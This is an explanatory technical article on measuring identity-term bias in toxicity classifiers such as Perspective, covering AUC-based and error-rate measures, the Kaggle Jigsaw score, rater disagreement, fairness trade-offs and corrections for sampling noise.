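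Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, make the same objection to all fairness measures based on AUCs. They show that every sensible AUC-based condition for two groups is a combination of five basic ones. Two of these amount to setting the AEGs to zero, and the other three require certain AUCs within and across groups to be equal. In their loan example, people who default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Reliable borrowers in one group mostly score above 0.8, with a few low scores, while those in the other group spread out between about 0.6 and 1. The AUCs match, but a bank with a high threshold would approve very different shares of the two groups' reliable borrowers. Vogel and colleagues propose training a model so that the groups' error rates agree at chosen points along the range of thresholds. An auditor can apply the same idea without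 training a model, by plotting each group's FPR and FNR against the threshold and comparing them over the range a site might use.

### Two versions of Perspective on the template set

Borkan and colleagues applied the five measures to versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity model, using the 2018 template set. Version 6 is the one that Jigsaw trained with added harmless text. The paper lists the 20 terms with the worst results out of 50, including these:

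| Term | BPSN AUC, v1 | BPSN AUC, v6 | BNSP AUC, v1 | BNSP AUC, v6 | Negative AEG, v1 | Negative AEG, v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "gay" | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| "lesbian" | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| "transgender" | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| "bisexual" | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
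| "queer" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| "black" | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| "nonbinary" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| "straight" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Version 1 scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" above toxic sentences without the word in 57% of pairs, which is worse than chance. But its subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so it could tell toxic from harmless sentences that contained the word. The fault was a shift in the scores of those sentences relative to others.

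Version 6 fixed much of this. The BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual", 0.84 for "gay" and 0.98 for "lesbian". The lowest BNSP AUC in the list, 0.94 for "straight", also improved. In a slide presentation, Conversation AI called the template results "real improvement", and the AUCs support that.

The AEGs support it only in part. For "gay", the negative AEG went from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence about another group in about 97% of pairs. The model had lowered these scores enough to bring most of them below those of the toxic sentences, but they remained near the top of the scores for harmless sentences. For "bisexual", the BPSN AUC improved from 0.97 to 0.99, but the negative AEG worsened from 0.35 to 0.41, so the word's harmless sentences outscored other harmless sentences in 91% of pairs instead of 85%.

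Terms other than "bisexual" also got worse. For eight of the 20 terms, the negative AEG moved at least 0.03 further from zero. "Queer" also got worse on the BPSN AUC, but only by 0.01. For "nonbinary", the gap widened in the opposite direction, with harmless sentences scoring unusually low. This may be because added harmless text lowers the scores of some terms more than others, which changes their order even when every score improves.

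Whether version 6 was better for "bisexual" therefore depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that deletes comments above a threshold would probably see fewer false positives, provided the threshold suited the new scores. If a site publishes the lowest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing the word might wait longer than before, relative to other harmless comments. The simple template sentences also help keep the AUCs high, because blunt insults score well above harmless sentences, so a group's scores can shift somewhat without putting the two in the wrong order. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) later used the same five measures on 120 terms, and also relied on the AEGs to detect shifts too small to change the order of toxic and harmless comments.

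The comparison can't be rerun through Perspective API after December 31, 2026, when the service closes. Perspective stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct migration support. Repeating the test was already difficult. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that Jigsaw retrained the model without a public log of changes and gave users no way to stay on a particular version. They cite a 2023 study in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later model cut the number labelled toxic by 49% and changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking.

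Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow some checks of older work. But stored scores can't show how version 1 or 6 would have handled a new sentence, so the rewording test of Seshadri and colleagues, for example, needs a live model. The template set is still usable with any other classifier.

### xAUC: the same comparison for any two groups

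Kallus and Zhou arrived at almost the same measures in the same year, from work on risk scores in criminal justice and lending. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, for groups a and b is

xAUC(a, b) = P(toxic comment from a scores higher than harmless comment from b),

with "toxic" and "harmless" in place of their general outcomes. If a is the subgroup and b the background, this is the BNSP AUC. Swapping a and b gives the BPSN AUC. A tester can also compare two named groups directly, such as comments about gay people and comments about Christians, without a background that mixes dozens of groups.

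Their summary measure is the difference between the two xAUCs. For "homosexual", it falls from 0.57 in version 1 of Perspective to 0.09 in version 6. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) also uses the absolute difference between the BPSN and BNSP AUCs as a fairness measure. The sign of the difference shows whether a group's scores tend to be too high or too low, but the difference is zero whenever the two AUCs are equal, even if both are low.

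Another of their variants shows which class causes the gap. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, they paired people of each race who had not reoffended with violent reoffenders of all races. The model ranked 70% of pairs correctly when the non-reoffender was Black and 78% when the non-reoffender was white. They then paired violent reoffenders of each race with everyone who had not reoffended, and the model ranked 77% of pairs correctly for Black reoffenders and 64% for white reoffenders. The second gap is larger, which suggests that much of the disparity came from white reoffenders with low risk scores. The positive and negative AEGs similarly isolate one class each when the data are comments.

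The imbalance found in COMPAS also appeared in census data about income. The model's AUC was slightly higher among Black people (0.92) than among white people (0.90). But the model ranked a high-earning Black person above a low-earning white person in only 87% of pairs, while it ranked a high-earning white person above a low-earning Black person in 94%. A different training method, designed for ranking, gave nearly the same results on both datasets.

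An xAUC is an average over individuals, and Kallus and Zhou recommend looking at the distribution behind it. In the COMPAS data, 15 white reoffenders ranked as safer than nearly all Black defendants who had not reoffended. The same check would help with Perspective's BPSN AUC of 0.84 for "gay". That figure could mean that every harmless sentence with the word outscores the same 16% of toxic background sentences. A threshold that caught 80% of the toxic sentences would then flag none of the harmless ones, while one that caught 90% would flag them all. An AUC of 0.84 could also mean that 16% of the harmless sentences outscore every toxic background sentence and the rest outscore none. Any threshold that caught even one toxic background sentence would then flag at least 16% of the harmless ones.

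Equal xAUCs also don't measure how many people errors affect. Kallus and Zhou note that the measure weights a random member of each group equally, however common the two outcomes are in each group. A group with 50 harmless comments and a group with 50,000 can have the same low BPSN AUC, although the errors affect far more people in the second group.

### The single score of the 2019 Kaggle competition

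In 2019 Jigsaw ran a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, using nearly two million comments from the Civil Comments platform, and needed a single number to rank the entries. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Conversation AI, and the winners combined the language model BERT with training weights that depended on the identities mentioned in a comment.

*Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) prints the formula for the score, and MLE-bench's *grade.py* has it as code. (MLE-bench is an OpenAI benchmark that tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions.) The formula first combines each of the three AUCs across nine identities with a power mean:

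M(m) = [ (1/9) · Σₛ mₛ⁻⁵ ]^(−1/5),

where mₛ is the AUC for identity s. It then takes a plain average of four parts:

Score = 0.25 · [ overall AUC + M(subgroup AUC) + M(BPSN AUC) + M(BNSP AUC) ].

The exponent of −5 gives low values extra weight. If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.57, as "gay" had in version 1 of Perspective, the ordinary mean is 0.91 and the power mean is 0.80.

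The final averaging undoes much of that, because the BPSN part counts for only a quarter of the score. Suppose a classifier's AUCs are all 0.99 except for a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for one small group. Its score is 0.946, higher than that of a classifier whose AUCs are all 0.94. Yet it would rate harmless comments about that group as more toxic than toxic comments about others in 43% of pairs, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

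The 2023 paper shows the problem with real models. Its BERT classifier has a published combined score of 0.89, but applying the formula to the paper's figures gives about 0.87. The classifier's BPSN AUC is 0.75 both for comments about Black people and for comments about gay people. The paper compares it with a much weaker model, a logistic regression with an overall AUC of 0.56 and a combined score of 0.57, and concludes that BERT has the better BPSN AUC for every group. However, the two models have identical rounded BPSN AUCs for these two groups.

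The weaker model's BNSP AUCs were 0.41 for Black people and 0.42 for gay people, so it tended to score toxic comments about these groups below harmless comments about other subjects. It had avoided some false positives by giving low scores to comments about these groups, whether toxic or not, so the tie doesn't mean that it was fair to them. A tester needs both the BPSN and BNSP AUCs to see this.

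The same caution applies to methods that target one type of error. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias in Toxic Comment*, trained a model to predict both toxicity and the identities in a comment, and tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity. They list a combined score, the subgroup AUC and the BPSN AUC as their bias measures, but not a separate BNSP AUC. The extra weight could push a group's scores too low, and the BNSP AUC is the measure most likely to show this.

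The Kaggle score also leaves out the AEGs, so the change for "bisexual" between the two Perspective versions would appear purely as an improvement. The score covers only nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and mental illness. It omits transgender people, so a team could ignore bias against them with almost no effect on its score.

Some later work reports a separate power mean for each of the three AUCs. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) does this for hate-speech classifiers, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) does it for language models compressed to save memory. Readers can use the three numbers to tell false positives from false negatives, but they can't see which group the errors affect.

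MLE-bench's version of the score differs in a way that makes its results hard to compare with others. Before it calculates anything, its code rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. With only two possible scores, and ties counted as half, the BPSN AUC becomes

1 − (subgroup FPR + background FNR) / 2.

In the bell-curve example with a shift of 0.3, the true BPSN AUC is 0.98, but the rounded version is 0.75 because the classifier flags half of the group's harmless comments at a threshold of 0.5. The rounded figure is closer to how the classifier would perform on a site using that threshold, but it no longer measures the ranking, and a different threshold would give a different result.

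## Measuring the same gaps on real comments

Template sentences show how a word affects a classifier's output, but not how often the classifier misclassifies what people write. To find that out, Borkan and colleagues published a large set of real comments alongside their five measures and ran versions 1 and 6 of Perspective on it.

### The Civil Comments data

The comments come from Civil Comments, a now-closed commenting platform for news sites. Crowd raters judged each of the 1,804,875 comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A comment's toxicity score is the share of its raters who chose one of the first two answers (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, 2019). If a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic, 8% of the comments are toxic.

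For about 450,000 comments, raters also used a list to mark which identities each comment mentioned. These labels capture indirect references that a search for identity terms could miss, such as references to same-sex marriage or to people without religious beliefs. The team used models from earlier rounds of labelling to preselect some comments that were likely to mention an identity, so the sample isn't random and probably under-represents comments that mention a group in a way the models didn't recognise. Reichert and colleagues report that 11.4% of the comments with identity labels are toxic.

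The share of toxic comments varies widely between identities:

| Comments mentioning | Number | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (All comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexuality | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexuality | 10,997 | 28.4% |

These labels record which groups a comment mentions, not which group it attacks. Many of the toxic comments in the heterosexuality row, for example, probably mention gay people too.

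### Two versions of Perspective on real comments

Both versions of Perspective had lower AUCs on the real comments than on the templates, and the AUCs varied more between groups. The groups with the worst results were largely the same in both tests. On real comments, the tendency to score harmless mentions of a group too high was strongest for Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for men, Christians and Asian people.

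The errors had a different pattern on real comments, though. On the templates, version 1 scored both toxic and harmless sentences with "gay" too high, with average equality gaps of 0.31 and 0.48. On real comments, the gap was usually above zero for harmless comments and below zero for toxic ones. Harmless comments about a group therefore tended to score higher than other harmless comments, while toxic comments about it tended to score lower than other toxic ones, which makes the classifier more likely to miss them. Borkan and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a skew towards toxicity, but that fits only the harmless comments. The two gaps suggest that Perspective was worse at telling toxic from harmless comments when a comment mentioned a group, and the low subgroup AUCs support this.

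Version 6 improved mainly on comments of fewer than 100 characters. For short comments about gay people, version 1's scores for harmless and toxic comments had overlapped almost completely, and version 6 gave the harmless ones lower scores. It also did better for most other groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, about whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training text.

The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths. Most of the harmless text Jigsaw had added was short, because the training data was most imbalanced at short lengths. The method may not have carried over to longer comments, or it may have had less bias to remove, since version 1 was less biased on them. Either way, the template results overstated the improvement. Template sentences are short, so the rise in the BPSN AUC for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84 is weak evidence of improvement on a site whose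 users write whole paragraphs.

### When one group's comments are harder to judge

Unlike template sentences, real comments about one group can be harder to judge than those about another. For example, people may disagree on how to judge many of the comments in a thread about same-sex marriage, but few in a thread about a football match.

Suppose a classifier can only tell clear comments from doubtful ones. Among clear comments 2% are toxic, and among doubtful ones 60%, whichever group they mention. The classifier flags every doubtful comment and no clear ones:

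| Per 1,000 comments | Comments in general | Comments about gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 600 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 400 |
| Truly toxic | 78 | 252 |
| FPR | 40/922 = 4% | 160/748 = 21% |
| FNR | 18/78 = 23% | 12/252 = 5% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60% | 60% |

This classifier ignores identity terms, yet its FPR is five times as high for comments about gay people, and its FNR is lower. A classifier that added a little to the score of every comment containing "gay" would produce gaps that look the same. Measures without a threshold also have this problem. The average equality gap for harmless comments would be 0.09 here, even though the classifier treats equally doubtful comments the same way.

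Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe it for risk scores in courts and banks. In their view, a decision is fair if everyone faces the same standard, which can be checked only among cases close to the threshold. An error rate averages over all cases with the same true outcome, most of them far from the threshold. It therefore depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the standard applied.

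Their argument for a single threshold compares the expected harm of deleting a comment with that of leaving it up. Let r be the probability that a comment is toxic, and suppose that deleting a harmless comment does four times as much harm as leaving a toxic one up. Deleting the comment then has an expected harm of 4(1 − r), and leaving it up has an expected harm of r, so deleting is better when r is above 0.8. As long as each kind of mistake does the same harm for all comments, 0.8 is the best threshold for every group, and unequal error rates are a by-product.

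Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a group's FPR can fall without any benefit to its members. One reason is a change in the mix of cases. To adapt their example to the table, if people posted another 1,000 clearly harmless comments about gay people, the FPR would drop from 21% to 9%, but the same 160 comments would still be wrongly flagged. Using data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, Corbett-Davies and Goel also made the risk estimates for Black defendants gradually less accurate by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The FPRs of Black and white defendants became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

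However, the argument for one threshold assumes that the score is a good estimate of r, and identity-term bias is an error in that estimate. The usual check is calibration, which tests whether comments with a given score are toxic equally often in every group. A model can pass this check and still have the fault that started this line of research. In Dixon and colleagues' training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that gave each of them a score of 0.58 would be perfectly calibrated for that group, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag them all. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with a bank that scores loan applicants only by the area they live in. Its scores can be calibrated even though it turns down creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults.

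### Comparing comments of similar difficulty

A tester can separate a classifier's bias from the difficulty of the comments by comparing comments that are about equally hard. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines a measure that is zero only if a classifier's decisions match those from one threshold applied to everyone's true probability. Nobody knows the true probability for a comment, so a practical test needs a substitute.

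In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google tested a classifier that penalises items that break the rules of an unnamed product. They used the average score from several human raters. Even among items within the rules, those from one group of users were more often close to the limit, where raters were unsure. The team argued that a model's mistake is understandable on an item that people are uncertain about.

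Their conditional comparison sorts the acceptable items by average rating, computes the difference in FPR at each level, and takes a weighted average:

conditional gap = Σₐ pₐ · [ FPR(subgroup, a) − FPR(others, a) ],

where a runs over the levels and the weights pₐ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or they can follow the subgroup's own mix of items, which better reflects what its members experience.

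In the example of clear and doubtful comments, the conditional gap is zero because the classifier treats both groups alike at each level. Suppose it also flags 5% of the clear, harmless comments about gay people because they contain the word "gay". The raw gap in FPR rises from 17 to 21 points. The conditional gap is 5 points for clear comments and 0 for doubtful ones. Clear comments make up 79% of the harmless comments about gay people, so the weighted gap is 3.9 points, which equals the part of the raw gap caused by the word. Weighting the two levels equally would give 2.5 points.

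In the Google product, a linear model had wrongly penalised items from one group of users 5.3 times as often as items from other users, and items from a second group 2.18 times as often. In the comparison by rating, the linear model's ratios were 2.62 and 1.76. The paper doesn't explain how the two sets of figures relate. If conditioning accounts for the change, difficulty explains more than half of the first group's excess and about a third of the second group's. Replacing the linear model with a small neural network cut the first group's ratio to 1.44, so at least some of that group's remaining gap was not inherent in the items.

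A tester could run the same analysis on Civil Comments by comparing false positives among comments that no rater called toxic, then among those that a fifth of raters called toxic, and so on. Wang and Song's within-template excess error is the strictest version of this comparison, because it compares groups only on identical sentences.

The test's result depends heavily on what it holds constant. Beutel and colleagues considered comparing items with the same use case, but a classifier could then do badly on every use case that one group prefers and still pass. Comparing items with the same rater score can also fail, if the raters are prejudiced. If they give harmless comments about gay people higher toxicity scores, the test will treat those comments as hard cases and not count flagging them as bias. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased and call for research on whether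 that is true.

Conditioning doesn't always remove a gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova examined COMPAS scores for people who did not reoffend. The odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

### Equal error rates or equal precision

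Differences in the share of toxic comments, or base rate, cause a second problem. A moderator who looks at a flagged comment wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood is the classifier's precision, the share of flagged comments that are truly toxic. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20% for every group, and apply it to the base rates in Civil Comments:

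| Per 1,000 comments | Base rate 8% (all comments) | Base rate 28.4% (mentioning homosexuality) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 64 | 227 |
| Harmless and flagged | 46 | 36 |
| Precision | 58% | 86% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 58% of the time in one column and 86% in the other. Chouldechova gives the general relation. If p is the base rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − FNR).

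If two groups have different base rates and the same precision, then by the formula they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Lowering the precision for comments about homosexuality to 58% while keeping the FNR at 20% would require an FPR of about 23%, or 163 wrongly flagged comments per 1,000 instead of 36. Keeping the FPR at 5% would instead require an FNR of 82%, so the classifier would miss most of the abuse. Raising the precision for all comments to 86% at the same FNR would require an FPR of 1.1%, which the classifier may not be able to reach.

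Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, toxic items have the same average score in both groups, and harmless items also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They also prove that the conditions can all hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these cases.

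Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If toxic comments average a and harmless ones average b, then p = p·a + (1 − p)·b, which gives b = (1 − a) · p/(1 − p). If toxic comments average 0.6 in both groups, harmless ones must average 0.03 at a base rate of 8% and 0.16 at a base rate of 28.4%. When a is the same in both groups, b can also be the same only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction. A calibrated but imperfect classifier for Civil Comments will therefore give the two groups different average scores on harmless comments, toxic comments or both. This conflict does not arise in the original templates, because half of the sentences for every term are toxic.

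The COMPAS dispute was about this choice. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some conflict between such measures was unavoidable.

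The argument for equal error rates is that unequal ones are unfair to the people being classified. Kleinberg and colleagues write that members of the group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average penalties for innocent members of two groups differ by that penalty times the gap in FPR. If a flag delayed a comment by 24 hours, a 17-point gap would make harmless comments about gay people wait about four hours longer on average. Beutel and colleagues chose to measure false positives for a similar reason, writing that calibration "does not reflect the experience of users".

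Equal precision and calibration matter more to people who act on the scores. If flags are correct 86% of the time for one subject and 58% for another, a moderator has good reason to treat them differently, and may approve flagged comments about gay people less readily. With calibrated scores, the moderator can treat a score of 0.7 the same way whatever the comment is about.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both equal error rates and equal precision as goals and defend using a single threshold. They argue that the best way to equalise FPRs is usually to give each group its own threshold. In the COMPAS data, if the best threshold for detention were a 25% risk of violent reoffending, equal FPRs would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the more lenient threshold, because most violent crime happens between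 people who know each other. Similarly, a higher threshold for comments about gay people would protect harmless comments but leave more abuse for gay readers to see.

They accept that errors may do more harm to some groups than to others, which could justify different thresholds. That seems plausible for comments, since deleting someone's description of their own life may do more harm than deleting a remark about a referee. Still, a site that deletes comments automatically has the strongest reason to watch its error rates, because no moderator will correct the mistakes. On real comments, it should compare error rates between groups at similar levels of difficulty. Otherwise, it may correct for the subject of a discussion rather than for a fault in the classifier.

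### Raters who disagree about what is toxic

Every measure so far assumes the labels are correct. Borkan and colleagues state this assumption and rely partly on having many ratings for each comment. More ratings reduce random mistakes but can't remove a view that most raters share. A cut-off also hides disagreement. If four out of ten raters call a comment toxic, it is labelled harmless, and flagging it counts as a false positive.

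In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels depend on who the raters are. Three groups of American raters judged the same 25,500 Civil Comments, a third of which mentioned Black people and a third LGBTQ people. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings on a four-point scale.

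The average differences were small. LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control group. But ratings of individual comments could differ a lot. On about 12% of comments, the African American group's average rating was at least a full point away from the control group's, and the figure was almost the same for the LGBTQ group. The disagreements went in both directions. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages were identical. Two random sets of five raters would also sometimes differ by a point, so the 12% overstates the effect of identity. But chance alone doesn't obviously explain why disagreement was more common on comments that mention identities.

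Two comments show how this affects error rates. Four of the five control raters judged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour, which all five LGBTQ raters judged toxic and none of the control raters did. Perspective scored the first comment at 0.50 and the second at 0.74. At a threshold of 0.7, it classified only the second as toxic, which matches the LGBTQ group's labels. By the control group's labels, the first result is a false negative and the second is a false positive.

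The choice of labels can also change which classifier looks best. Goyal and colleagues trained the same type of language model on each group's ratings. On HateCheck, the model trained on LGBTQ ratings had the highest AUC of the three, 0.79 compared with 0.75 for the control model. On the Civil Comments test data, which general raters labeled, it had the lowest, 0.87 compared with 0.90. A tester who had only the Civil Comments labels would have rejected the model that did best on HateCheck, though this doesn't establish that the LGBTQ raters were right.

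To avoid relying on raters, Reichert and colleagues collected 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity, and assumed that none were toxic, so any flag counted as a false positive. Such a set can't be used to measure missed abuse, and politicians' tweets are probably more guarded than most people's comments.

### Comments about a group and comments by its members

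Identity terms and identity labels can be used to measure only bias in how a classifier treats comments about a group. Testing for bias against comments written by members of the group requires information about who wrote each comment. Beutel and colleagues relied on the small number of users who had volunteered their demographic details.

Studies of tweets usually use dialect as a stand-in for group membership. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) used an existing model to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English. Their classifier's false positive rate for the label "abusive" was 8.9% for tweets in African American English and 4.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. It also mislabeled abusive or hateful tweets as normal or spam less often when they were in African American English.

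These gaps have the same two weaknesses as those for mentions. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, report that raters had labelled 84% of the African American English tweets in the same collection as toxic, compared with 26% of the others. With base rates so far apart, some gap in FPR would appear even if the classifier ignored dialect. But the base rates may also reflect bias, because raters who don't know the dialect can mistake ordinary expressions for insults. Halevy and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this bias shrinks when raters are prompted to consider the likely race of a tweet's author.

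In another of their datasets, 98% of the African American English tweets were labelled toxic. That left about 13 non-toxic ones in the test set, so the published FPR of 31% for a standard language model means that it misclassified four tweets. They also examined 17 tweets in this dialect where their own classifier disagreed with the label, and judged the label wrong in six. They were not neutral judges, but one of the six is a tweet about growing up poor and eating cottage cheese, which raters had labelled toxic.

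Halevy and colleagues distrusted the labels, so they added a measure that doesn't use them. It is the share of African American English tweets that a classifier passes as non-toxic, divided by the same share for other tweets. For the standard model on the second dataset, the ratio was 0.10. Two versions of a training method designed to stop classifiers from over-reacting to group names left it at 0.10, so a remedy for that bias may not help with bias against a dialect. Like demographic parity, the measure counts any real difference in toxicity between the groups as bias, so it can't replace error rates.

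## How sampling noise inflates the reported gaps

A false-positive rate based on 13 tweets, like the one from Halevy and colleagues, depends heavily on chance. Another 13 tweets might easily have given two or six false positives instead of four. Over many test sets, this noise averages out in a single rate, but it makes the FPED too high on average and leaves it above zero even for a classifier that treats every group the same.

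### Why an even-handed classifier gets a positive FPED

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about every group, and a tester has 100 harmless comments about each. By chance, the classifier might flag 7 of the comments with "deaf" and 13 of those with "Muslim". One rate is 3 points too low and the other is 3 points too high. These errors cancel in the average, but the FPED adds up absolute gaps, so each error adds 3 points to it.

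Lum, Zhang and Bower give the general argument in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Let Yₖ be the measured rate for group k, μₖ its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ the averages over all K groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so

E|Yₖ − Ȳ| ≥ |E[Yₖ − Ȳ]| = |μₖ − μ̄|.

The expected measured gap is at least as large as the true gap, and it is larger whenever noise can change the gap's sign. Averaging the measured gaps over all K groups gives the mean absolute deviation, (1/K) · Σₖ |Yₖ − Ȳ|. If all groups are equally frequent, this is the FPED divided by K.

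The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. If a term has n independent harmless comments and a true FPR of p, its measured FPR has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. When all K terms have the same true rate, noise alone therefore gives an expected FPED of about

K · √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n).

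For 50 terms with a true FPR of 0.10:

| Harmless comments per term | Standard deviation of each term's FPR | Expected FPED from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 757 | 1.1 points | 0.43 |
| 100 | 3 points | 1.2 |
| 25 | 6 points | 2.4 |

The first row matches the size of the 2018 template set, where the original model's FPED was probably about 7.4 per run, so sampling noise explains little of it. A test set of real comments might realistically have only 25 harmless examples of a rare term. With so few examples, a perfectly even-handed classifier would get an FPED almost as high as the 2.77 that Liu and Avci published for a real classifier.

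Subtracting the figure in the last column from a measured FPED would overcorrect, because noise adds less to large gaps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 points adds an average of 2.4 points to a true gap of zero, 0.5 points to a true gap of 3, and almost nothing to a true gap of 6. The inflation is worst for the fairest classifiers, so as true gaps approach zero, the measured gaps shrink by less than the true ones.

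Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. They tried six summaries, including the variance and the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and all six were too high. The excess grew with the number of groups, because each group got smaller. An auditor who measured bias across 15 age groups and across 40 languages could therefore find more bias by language even if the true differences were the same. More groups inflate the FPED further because it has more gaps to add up. The FPED expected from noise is 1.2 when 5,000 harmless comments are spread over 50 terms, and 3.4 when they are spread over 100.

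### A corrected measure of spread

There is no simple formula for the excess in the mean absolute deviation, but there is one for the variance. The variance of the measured rates is, on average, the variance of the true rates plus the average sampling variance. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the second part:

corrected variance = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² − (1/K) · Σₖ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ,

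where nₖ is the number of comments behind each rate. They set negative results to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of several medical or social studies have long used it.

Suppose the FPRs of 50 terms have a variance of 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 comments per term and rates around 0.10, sampling noise accounts for about 0.0009 of that variance. The remaining 0.0016 corresponds to a true standard deviation of 4 points.

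The correction is weakest for very small groups. If a classifier flags none of the 25 harmless comments that mention a term, the formula estimates the noise in that rate as zero. With a true FPR of 0.10, this happens about 7% of the time.

### Why the bootstrap adds noise a second time

To find out how uncertain the estimate is, testers usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the measure on many such sets and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The R package *Fairmetrics* (2025) provides bootstrap intervals for differences and ratios between groups because, according to its paper, existing software gives only single figures. These intervals are reasonable for a signed difference between two large groups, because noise doesn't push that difference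 in a particular direction.

For a variance or a sum of absolute gaps, the ordinary bootstrap goes badly wrong. Sampling noise has already scattered the measured rates around the true ones. Each bootstrap set then scatters its own rates around the measured ones, by about the same amount again. For a resampled rate Yₖ*, Lum and colleagues derive

Var(Yₖ*) = 2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²,

which is almost twice the variance of the original rate. Applying the corrected estimator to each bootstrap set removes only about half of this noise. Their double-corrected estimator subtracts the full amount, using Yₖ* in place of the unknown μₖ.

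They tested the estimators on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 members each or ranged from 10 to 90. The true rates were either 0.8 for every group or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

| Simulated groups | True variance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
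|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 0.055 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 0.055 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

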